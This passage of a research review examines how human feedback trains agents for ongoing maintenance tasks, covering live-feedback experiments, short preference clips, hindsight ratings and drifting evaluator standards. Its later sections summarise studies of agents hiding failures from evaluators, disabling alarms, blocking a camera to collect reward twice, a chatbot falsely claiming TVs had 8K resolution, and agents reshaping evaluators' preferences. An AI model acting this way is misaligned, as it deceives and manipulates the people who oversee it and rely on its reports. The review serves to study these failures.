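When the moves that earned praise stop working, an agent that has learned only those moves has no basis for choosing others, but an agent that has learned to value reaching the water can plan a new route. The blocked-maze result is some evidence that live feedback can teach an agent what the trainer wants, although more than half of the successful agents failed the test.

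The continuing maze was still a goal task that restarted. Knox and Stone write that it can be seen as "simply tricking the agent". The frog always restarted in the same cell, and its earlier behaviour did not change the maze. Only the accounting of reward continued from one trip to the next. Nothing decayed, so the trainers never had to weigh a good result now against a hidden harm later. They could also see the whole maze.

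The objective was also discounted, by a factor of 0.99 per move. Each move took 0.8 seconds, so a reward one minute ahead counted for less than half as much as an immediate one. These agents still looked further ahead than those in most earlier projects with human reward, which used discount factors of 0.9 or below, but maintaining a building requires an agent that looks months ahead.

The sessions lasted a few minutes, and people gave feedback often. The researchers excluded anyone who pressed a key fewer than twice per 100 moves, or about once every 40 seconds, for not following the instructions. People usually supervise a boiler much less closely, and the results don't show how well an agent would do with a trainer who comments once a week.

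### Planning only nearby

VI-TAMER could update every state because the maze had only 30. In larger tasks, most algorithms concentrate on states the agent can soon reach. Knox and Stone call this local bias. They tested it with a variant called aVI-TAMER, which simulates routes of up to 40 moves from the agent's current cell and updates only the cells along them.

Local planning removed most of the benefit of making the task continuing. All agents had a discount factor of 0.99, and sessions now ran for up to ten trips or 450 moves. In the continuing maze, the median agent with full planning first reached the water after 70 moves, compared with 250 for the median agent with local planning. These groups had 22 and 19 trainers respectively, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). A third group of 18 trainers used agents with local planning in the episodic maze, and these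 agents did about as well as those with local planning in the continuing maze.

The continuing maze may still have had one advantage. Of the agents that completed an early trip by the shortest route, four of 11 later got worse in the continuing maze, compared with seven of nine in the episodic one (p = 0.09).

Knox and Stone suspect that generous feedback caused the trouble. Every cell starts with a value of 0. Because most feedback is positive, the cells near the agent soon have positive values, while cells it has not considered stay at 0. The agent therefore stays where it is, and each further update raises the values of the familiar cells. The trainer can't correct this by rewarding moves near the water, because the agent never makes them.

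One solution is to start with high values everywhere, so that unexplored cells look attractive. Knox and Stone rejected this for complex tasks because the agent would explore everything, against the trainer's feedback, and people would find it frustrating and unresponsive. In the later article they suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead. Reward centering should have a similar effect, since a familiar cell with average praise would look no better than an unexplored one. Testing reward centering with live trainers would be an obvious experiment.

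Mountain car gave a more encouraging result for continuing tasks. Knox and Stone reused the 19 reward models and made the task continuing by returning the car to the start whenever it reached the top. The continuing version did better than the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and at 0.99 the car was about 153 steps faster per trip. But with local planning, performance still peaked at 0.7, fell steadily after that and was especially poor above 0.9. Even at the best setting, the car was only about eight steps faster than when it ignored the future altogether, and that difference could be due to chance.

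Full planning is usually infeasible for real maintenance tasks, so Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for applications at the time and treated far-sighted learning as a research problem.

### Adding a way to fail

In the original episodic maze, a trainer who punished everything would still teach the agent to reach the water quickly, because that was the only way to end the episode and the punishment. Knox and Stone therefore added a black pit closer to the start than the water. Falling in ended the episode or, in the continuing version, sent the agent back to the start. A trainer who punished everything would now teach the agent to jump into the pit.

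This experiment randomly assigned people to all four combinations of full or local planning and episodic or continuing task, so it gives the cleanest comparison of the episodic and continuing versions. The discount factor was again 0.99, and each group had 14 to 16 people. With full planning, agents were far more likely to reach the water ten times in the continuing version (p < 0.0001). With local planning, there was again no clear difference, although Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap.

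In the episodic version, the local planners reached the water ten times more often than the full planners (p = 0.04). A likely explanation is that full planning is better at finding positive circuits. Given the same generous feedback, a more capable agent could therefore do the actual task worse, because it pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

### Later work with live feedback

More recent work has replaced TAMER's simple reward model with neural networks but has not compared episodic and continuing tasks again. *CREW* (2024) describes a study in which 50 people guided agents in real time, which it calls the largest of its kind. Its method builds on Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that is still myopic. Two of the tasks, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, had episodes of at most 15 seconds. Episodes that short limit how much an agent can gain by circling and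 leave no time for anything to decay.

*GUIDE* (2024) collects continuous scores from a trainer while the agent learns. It also fits a reward model to those scores and uses the model's rewards when the trainer leaves. A maintenance agent would need something similar, since its evaluators can't watch all day. But it would have to rely on the fitted model for far longer than any of these experiments lasted, and if the model gave too much reward to a loop of behavior, it would keep doing so until someone checked.

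Eggers and colleagues tried to correct directly for trainers' generosity. Their version of TAMER scores how well the trainer's feedback matches the task's true reward, and when the score drops too low, it randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. In three small trials on a grid game, it did better than ordinary TAMER when the feedback was too positive and no worse when the feedback was right. But the method needs the true reward to recognise misplaced praise, and designers who had it would have much less need for a trainer.

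*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, mainly because trainers' standards shift during a session. This should also help with generosity that raises every score equally, since it doesn't change which moment scores higher. The method would not correct praise that favours one action over another, such as the extra point for cleaning a filter that is already clean.

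## Experiments on what evaluators are shown

People who train a live agent see everything it does while they watch, whereas people who compare recorded clips see only selected moments. Even those moments may not show the state that matters.

### Clips of one or two seconds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them any score. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, agents in the robot tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results in the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

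The researchers chose the clip length to save evaluators' time. Evaluators needed a while to work out what was happening in a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers used the shortest clips for which this was true. They did not take into account how long an action takes to have consequences.

The instructions also read "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and for the Atari games they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation. In effect, evaluators following these instructions would judge clips by partial return, not regret.

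Such short clips worked because in most of these tasks a person can judge the behaviour at any moment, for example by seeing whether a pendulum is upright. But the original reward for the robots also penalised large torques, the turning forces in their joints, and the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching the clips can't see torque. Large torques wear out a real robot's joints, so a maintenance agent would have to learn about them in some other way.

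Christiano and colleagues also removed episode endings, because endings give away information about the task. If a robot's episode stops when it falls, and its predicted rewards are mostly positive, the robot will learn to stay upright even if no evaluator has compared a fall with anything. The researchers replaced this ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the end of the game from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous episode even though the game still reset. Deep preference learning therefore began with tasks that were close to continuing.

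To choose which pairs of clips to show evaluators, the system fitted three reward models to different random samples of the comparisons. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept the ones on which the models disagreed most. The researchers tested each part of the method by removing it, with a program making the comparisons instead of people. In some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing them by disagreement. In the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips and would have needed many more comparisons to match the original results.

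Performance was also poor when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. Any one-second clip of such a rally looks like competent play, because a viewer can't tell from it that the agent never tries to win the point. A heating agent that holds a room at 20°C but never has the boiler serviced would look just as competent in a clip that short.

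### How the sampling window decides the verdict

For the ventilation unit, which policy evaluators prefer can depend entirely on which days the clips come from. Suppose that a simulator resets the unit every 20 days and that evaluators see five-day clips from between resets, so a clip can start on any of the first 16 days. The neglectful policy runs the unit every day, so all its clips have a partial return of 5. The careful policy cleans the filter on day 20, so one of its 16 possible clips has a partial return of 4, and their average is 4.94.

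| Days from which clips come | Careful policy | Neglectful policy |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| First 22 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| First 23 | 4.79 | 4.68 |
| Long run | 4.75 | 3.33 |

Showing evaluators three more days reverses their preference for neglect. Without those days, if evaluators judge by partial return, collecting more comparisons would only make that preference more certain. Evaluators who gave proper weight to a broken unit would choose correctly, but only one of the 16 clips of neglect shows the unit breaking.

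### Choosing more informative comparisons

Newer methods choose comparisons more systematically than by disagreement among three models. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most useful measurements. They describe each run of behaviour by its discounted totals of certain features, which for the ventilation unit could be days of running, cleaning and repair. If x is the list of differences between two runs, the information collected so far is the matrix

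V = λI + sum of xxᵀ over all the pairs compared

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The algorithm picks the pairs that most increase the determinant of V, which favours pairs that differ in ways earlier pairs did not. It also saves up questions and asks them in batches, so that several people can answer at once. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, with computer-generated preferences, this selection gave the best performance and needed far fewer comparisons.

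The method handles tasks that never end, but only with discounting. Discounting lets it cut each run short once the remaining rewards carry little weight, whereas average reward provides no such cut-off. At γ = 0.99, a run of about 460 steps leaves out less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

Pair selection also can't provide information that no clip contains. In the first 20 days of the ventilation example, no clip includes a repair day. The clips differ only in whether they include a cleaning, so an efficient selector would concentrate on that difference. Evaluators judging by partial return would then favour running over cleaning, and the agent would learn this mistaken preference sooner.

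Some methods create new clips instead. *CRED* (2026) samples several reward functions that fit evaluators' answers so far, works out the best behaviour under each, and asks evaluators to compare the results. It also designs new environments, since a single environment may not show every feature that matters. For the ventilation unit, a useful environment would be one where the filter is a day from failure. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) also constructs its questions. When tuning the controller of a simulated path-following robot, it did better than a method that chose questions from a fixed pool.

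Many of these methods search for the question with the highest information gain, the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes this calculation practical for neural network reward models. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds a model of which features the evaluator will attend to in each comparison. This matters for maintenance because comparing two clips that differ only in filter wear provides no information about the reward if the evaluator doesn't look at the wear.

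Careful selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one selection method with random choice in training language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection didn't consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was preventing occasional collapses in one small model's general ability.

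Oh and colleagues suggest that the models' answers were already varied enough for random pairs to be informative. Clips of maintenance are much more repetitive. If a building has one ten-day failure a year, only 14 of the 365 possible five-day clips (about 4 per cent) include any part of it. If clips were chosen at random, evaluators would spend most of their time on uneventful days.

### Showing evaluators what happened next

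Another approach is to show evaluators the consequences before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for chatbots that give advice. Someone who rates advice straight away must predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards false optimism. In RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), a language model simulates the user's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing both.

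Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the chatbot could see a table describing three options, while the user had to ask about them. The researchers scored the user's choice as follows:

- choosing nothing scored 0
- choosing an option that failed the user's requirement scored −1
- choosing a suitable option scored the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid.

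A language model acted as the evaluators and supplied 11,000 comparisons per task. When it gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had this resolution, when neither did. When the language model gave feedback with hindsight, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

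The researchers then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The study is good evidence that an immediate rating can fail to reflect a bad outcome, even one that follows a single decision. It doesn't show that people give better training feedback with hindsight, because a language model supplied all the training feedback.

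For the ventilation unit, hindsight would mean continuing each clip in a simulation. In the earlier comparison, which started at a wear of 15, two more days were enough to put the careful policy ahead, but a clip that starts with a clean filter needs 17 more days. The simulation also requires an assumption about which policy runs the unit after the clip ends. If the neglectful policy continues, evaluators will see a breakage and may blame it on the first five days, when running the unit was right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to later events.

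### Changing how evaluators judge

A cheaper remedy might be to tell evaluators what to look for. Using the delivery game again, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards judging by partial return or by regret. They displayed the relevant figure for each clip, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The table shows where people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model:

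| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Displaying the figure had a clear effect, but a real system couldn't display it, since calculating it requires the reward function the system is meant to learn. Training people to use regret worked only in the game they had trained on. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The untrained group in the new game already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

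The reworded questions replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In a version of the game with random events, neither of the two alternative wordings moved people significantly towards its intended model. One wording, meant to direct attention to expected outcomes, moved them towards judging decisions instead. Wording evidently matters, but its effects are hard to predict, and these groups were small.

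Making people follow a preference model more closely doesn't always improve the reward function. Training people to judge by partial return led to worse policies than not training them. The researchers attribute this to the information that choices based on partial return leave out.

For upkeep tasks, showing evaluators the hidden condition, such as a filter's wear, may be enough. The evaluator described earlier, who couldn't see wear, chose a clip with a cleaning 54 per cent of the time, whether the filter was new or nearly worn out. If the clip displayed the wear and the evaluator understood it, the regret model predicts they would choose the cleaning 32 per cent of the time for a new filter and over 99.9 per cent of the time for one at a wear of 15. Such a display needs a sensor but no knowledge of the reward. None of these experiments tested one.

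### Upkeep that evaluators cannot see

Without such a sensor, evaluators have to guess what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what an agent learns when the training system treats these guesses as accurate. Their evaluators see only part of each run, form a belief about the rest and judge by the return they expect under that belief. Standard training then maximises apparent return, which can differ from the true return in two directions:

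overestimation = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimation = max(0, true return − apparent return)

Lang and colleagues identify two resulting failures. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the truly best policy would, and evaluators overestimate it more. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate the agent less than they would the best policy, but the agent earns a lower true return because it gives up value to make its work visible. They prove that if the events of a run fully determine what evaluators see, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with any truly best policy that looks worse.

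In their examples, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads its log. If the agent can suppress error messages and the evaluator is too trusting, the agent learns to hide failed installations. In another case, a successful installation leaves no message. An evaluator who is too sceptical assumes the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

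Upkeep is often silent in the same way. Suppose evaluators can see that the ventilation unit was off for a day but not whether anyone cleaned the filter. The agent can document the cleaning, but it loses half a day's reward by doing so. At a wear of 19, a clean filter is worth 0.95 more than a dirty one, so an evaluator who thinks it more than 53 per cent likely that the agent did nothing will prefer the documented cleaning. The agent will learn to document every cleaning, which is overjustification, and its true average reward will fall from 0.95 to 0.925. Disabling the wear alarm so that a neglected unit looked healthy would be deceptive inflation.

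Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what evaluators could see and what they would believe. With this information, the algorithm found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases where standard training had failed to find it. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward ambiguous. No amount of data removes this ambiguity if two situations always look the same to evaluators. For example, if a worn filter let through harmful dust that nobody could see or smell, comparisons could not show how much people cared about it.

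The method also requires knowing what evaluators believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory further by attributing feedback to what the evaluator thinks the agent did rather than what it actually did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, have a second model search the agent's full record for deception while a verifier checks its claims. This could expose a disabled alarm, but it could not reveal wear that was never recorded.

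### Judging by outcomes or by foresight

It may seem obvious that evaluators should see outcomes whenever they can. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that this is dangerous with very capable agents, which could learn plans that produce good-looking outcomes in ways no evaluator understands. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains an agent to maximise

immediate reward + approval

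where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent gives no weight to later rewards, so training gives it no reason to prepare a trick that pays off several steps later.

In one of the three MONA tests, an agent had to push a box into a hole, and the episode was supposed to end when a camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, earning the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. A maintenance agent that can reach its own wear sensor could interfere with it in a similar way.

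In another test, a language model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans using only the summaries. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, while MONA did not. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries.

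Farquhar and colleagues cite this result against RLHS. They accept that hindsight can address a chatbot's flattering answer, a single-step problem that MONA can't solve. But they would rather handle such problems by improving oversight of each step, because feedback based on outcomes can also reward tricks that take several steps. Liang and colleagues partly address this concern, because their simulator doesn't see the chatbot's claims and so the chatbot can't influence the outcome by exaggerating. That protection is weaker in maintenance, where the agent's actions have to affect the simulated outcome.

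A simulation can also be wrong about decay. If it assumed that filters last 25 days, running the unit at a wear of 19 would look harmless, and evaluators would approve the decision that breaks the unit. Every simulation must also end, so an agent judged on 60 simulated days gains by postponing costs until day 61.

Foresight fails if the overseer doesn't know that something decays. A fully myopic agent can't learn from experience that skipping a cleaning leads to a breakage, so that information has to come from the overseer's approval. The loss from a breakage is so much larger than the gain from a day of running that an overseer who thought a breakage at least 11 per cent likely would give cleaning enough approval. An overseer who had never heard of filter wear would give cleaning no approval, and the agent would let the unit break every time.

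The camera test also suggests that rough foresight can be enough. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, even a lot of it, some planning horizon still gave good performance without the trick. For the ventilation unit, a horizon of three days would be enough without any approval, because cleaning at a wear of 19 earns 2 over three days, while running earns 1. If the failure came a year later, the horizon would have to be longer than a year, which would also give the agent a year to carry out a trick.

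Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most of those systems' reward hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the camera test with approval from a learned model. The agents were trained less than in the original experiment and did not perform as well as the task allowed. More training might improve their performance or might bring back the reward hacking.

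One source of approval that Farquhar and colleagues consider is a better-informed forecaster, such as a research team. This option suits maintenance because the missing knowledge is often about how things wear out, which an engineer may already know. Records of how filters failed under human care could inform the forecast without revealing the outcome of the agent's own action. Those records would not yet exist for a new kind of equipment.

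## Evidence on how evaluators' standards change over time

Even evaluators who can see everything that matters may judge it differently next year. Suppose a caretaker accepts a filter with a wear of 15 in January and rejects one with the same wear in June. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Her answers vary at random, and she could have given either one on either day.
- She has changed her mind, perhaps after learning that dirty filters make asthma worse.
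- The filters she has seen lately were cleaner, so 15 now looks dirty by comparison.
- The agent has changed her standard, for instance by sending her weekly messages about dust.

When an evaluator gives two different labels, the reward model receives the same data whatever caused the difference, but the right response depends on the cause. The model should average out random variation, but adopt the new standard if the evaluator changed her mind. If recent examples shifted her standard, the agent's own work may keep shifting it as the model tries to follow. And if the agent itself changed her standard, learning from the new labels would reward it for doing so.

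### Random answers and changes of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of child dependents. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which came up twice, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

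When shown the same pair repeatedly, people gave an answer other than their usual one 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Someone whose preferences never changed could produce these figures. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person gives the less likely answer 6 per cent of the time if the options differ by about 2.75 points and 20 per cent of the time if they differ by about 1.4. The measure also pools repeats within a session with repeats several days apart, so it can't distinguish random answers from changes of mind.

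Two other results suggest that some people did change. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). They also trained a neural network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people who were least consistent overall, its errors increased with the number of questions since training. This increase was significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. A constant rate of random answers wouldn't explain the increase, but growing carelessness could, so the result doesn't prove that people changed their minds.

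The 147 most consistent people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems should also collect people's reasons.

Nobody in the kidney study saw what became of a patient. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied people who could find out how a chatbot's advice had worked out. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate a conversation straight away, and again when an email on the same subject suggested that they might have acted on the advice. The extension recorded 182 conversations, and people rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The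 table shows how ratings on a five-point scale changed:

| Rating | Rose | Fell | Mean change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People changed their trust rating for 40 of the 71 conversations, or 56 per cent. This is far more often than people reversed their choices in the kidney study, but moving one point on a scale is a smaller change than choosing a different patient. With eight participants and five ratings tested, a single p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence of a general decline in trust. Every rating became less favourable on average, which is stronger evidence.

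The interviews help to explain why. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe that turned out to be confusing and disappointing. Neither seems to have changed what they wanted from a chatbot. They had learned more about the answer, so their later rating measured the same standard more accurately. The same would be true of a caretaker who approved a filter on Monday and found the unit broken on Friday. A learner that treated her second judgement as a new preference would wrongly conclude that she had once found breakdowns acceptable.

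One participant's standard seems to have changed. The repeated surveys made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she became more critical of its praise. If a maintenance system regularly asks people for ratings, the asking itself could change their standards in the same way.

### Standards that follow recent experience

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that people's standards can shift with the mix of cases they see. In the first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgements of the other students, who saw the same mix throughout, hardly changed.

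The shift still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them to be. It also appeared with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rarer, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the study most like evaluating an agent, people reviewed 240 research proposals and decided which to allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

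Rising standards could make a good maintenance agent look as if it has stopped improving. If the agent halves the faults in a building, evaluators may start to report faults they used to overlook, so complaints may barely fall.

People who live with gradual decline may make the opposite mistake and get used to it. This is often called a shifting baseline, a term from fisheries science, where each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so nobody counted earlier losses. Levari and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect support. In one, when blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. By analogy, evaluators in a building with more and more dirty filters would stop objecting to the mildly dirty ones. But these experiments changed how often clear cases appeared within a single task, whereas in slow decay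 the same object gets a little worse over months or years.

An extreme case shows how both mistakes could affect the ventilation unit. Suppose an evaluator always objects to the dirtiest fifth of the filters she sees. Under the careful policy, wear ranges from 0 to 19, so she objects to 16 and above. An agent that wants to avoid objections starts cleaning at 15. She then sees wear of 0 to 15 and objects to 13 and above, so the agent starts cleaning at 12. Average reward has dropped from 0.95 to 0.92, although the unit was never going to break. Now suppose she looks after a whole building in which every filter is slowly getting dirtier. She still objects to one filter in five, so her ratings show no decline. Levari and colleagues' results don't show that people's standards are this relative, but any shift toward relative standards would hide some of the decay.

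Rarity can also make people less likely to report a problem. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a standardised effect of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true effect is probably smaller than 1.80.

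The direction of the shift seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) in which people sorted items into categories. As a category's members became rarer, people widened the category if they got no feedback but narrowed it if they were told after every answer whether they had been right. They probably narrowed it because they kept learning that they had been right to report nothing. The meta-analysis also found larger shifts in visual search with feedback after each trial than without feedback.

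Results from more realistic tasks are less consistent. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on images of cancerous and normal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells, but without it neither group shifted significantly. In *Hip fracture or not?*, when fractures were rare, experts became less willing to report them and novices became more willing.

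Evaluators of upkeep often get no quick feedback, because it may take months to find out whether a filter they approved was good enough. Levari and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide when people rate a building's general condition, at least for untrained evaluators. The visual search results matter more for a technician who opens one unit after another, almost all of them sound, and learns each time that nothing was wrong. That technician is likely to miss the occasional bad unit.

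### When the agent changes the standard

The evaluator's standard can also change because of what the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this formally as a dynamic-reward decision process, which adds θ to the usual states, actions and rewards. θ is the evaluator's current outlook, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the state of the world.

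The difficulty is deciding which θ should judge each step. A natural choice is the outlook the person has at the time, which gives the real-time reward:

real-time reward = R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + …

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first he hates them and scores them −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores them +100. If the system plans three or more steps ahead, converting him earns more reward than leaving him alone. Bob's outlook is part of the environment that affects reward, so the system can do this without any intention to manipulate him.

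Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible outlooks, predictable effects and no way back to the original outlook. An agent that plans far enough ahead will change the outlook if the best average reward is higher after the change than without it.

This result is especially relevant to maintenance because average reward is measured over an indefinitely long future. Suppose the ventilation agent could spend 30 days persuading people that stale air is fine, earning nothing in the meantime. Afterwards they give every day a reward of 1, even when the unit is under repair. The average rises from 0.95 to 1, and the agent makes up the lost reward after 600 days. As with stockpiling spare filters, an agent that maximises average reward would accept a campaign of any length. With discounting, the 30-day campaign would be worthwhile only if γ were above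 about 0.998. Once people's standards have dropped, the agent has no reason to clean the filter again. The evaluators can see the broken unit and no longer mind it, so this differs from exploiting their partial view of the agent's work.

Short planning horizons are not a complete solution either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now but damages their trust later. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it.

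They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Encourages making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
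| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't affect how their outlook develops | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Can still favour influence that works at once |
| Privileged reward | Whichever outlook the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook the person could come to have | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

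TAMER, in which people reward an agent as it acts, has been classified as similar to real-time reward. Final reward makes no sense for a continuing task, since there is no end at which to ask for an evaluation. With initial reward, an agent maintaining a building would follow the first tenants' wishes indefinitely.

ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, may suit maintenance better than their examples. It requires the agent's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every possible outlook. For Bob, this rules out everything except inaction. In a building, doing nothing means letting the equipment fail, and almost anyone would prefer some upkeep. The requirement is weak, however, because a policy that merely halved the number of failures would also pass. ParetoUD therefore also excludes any policy that could be improved under one outlook without becoming worse under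 another. Several very different policies may still satisfy both conditions.

These are theoretical results illustrated with toy examples, so they show what an objective would reward, not how often real agents change people's standards. Labels from the people an agent serves can't show that either. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how people's outlooks would have developed if the system had done nothing. To estimate it, a building manager could ask people who have never dealt with the agent to judge the same clips as the tenants. If their standards stayed the same while the tenants' standards fell, the agent might be the cause, but getting used to a worse building could produce the same pattern.

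### Comparing only within a short window

If standards drift slowly, judgements made close together should share roughly the same standard. *Pref-GUIDE* uses this idea to reprocess live scores from 50 people who had guided agents in three computer games for five or ten minutes each. It takes windows of ten consecutive scores, each covering about five seconds, and turns every pair of scores in a window into a comparison, giving 45 comparisons per window. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records a tie.

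For the 15 people with the best results on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons did better in all three games than agents trained on the raw scores. Across all 50 people, they did slightly worse in one game. Removing the time window reduced performance. Drifting standards could explain this, but so could the fact that moments close together tend to show similar situations, which makes them easier to compare even if the evaluator's standard is constant. The researchers' other evidence of drift is that people gave very different scores to similar-looking behaviour, which random inconsistency would also explain.

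A second version, which trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on every comparison, did even better. Voting cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't correct a shift that affects everyone in the same direction, such as one caused by problems becoming rarer for all of them.

The window has a more serious drawback for upkeep, because restricting comparisons to a short period removes slow changes in the building as well as in the evaluator. A filter, for example, doesn't get noticeably dirtier in five seconds. One alternative is to show evaluators a clip from last year next to one from this year and ask which is better. They judge both by today's standards, so a change in their standards that affects both clips equally cancels out, while the decay remains visible. This works only if the recordings show the wear.

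### How long should the window be?

Suppose we predict an evaluator's next score for a fixed condition, such as a wear of 15, by averaging the last n scores. Each score contains random noise with standard deviation s, and the evaluator's standard moves by d, always in the same direction, from one score to the next.

Averaging n scores reduces the variance of the noise to s²/n. But the scores in the window are on average (n + 1)/2 steps older than the one we want to predict, so the average lags behind by d(n + 1)/2. Together,

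expected squared error = (d(n + 1)/2)² + s²/n

(leaving out the noise in the next score itself, which no window can reduce). A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The error is smallest when n²(n + 1) = 2s²/d², so

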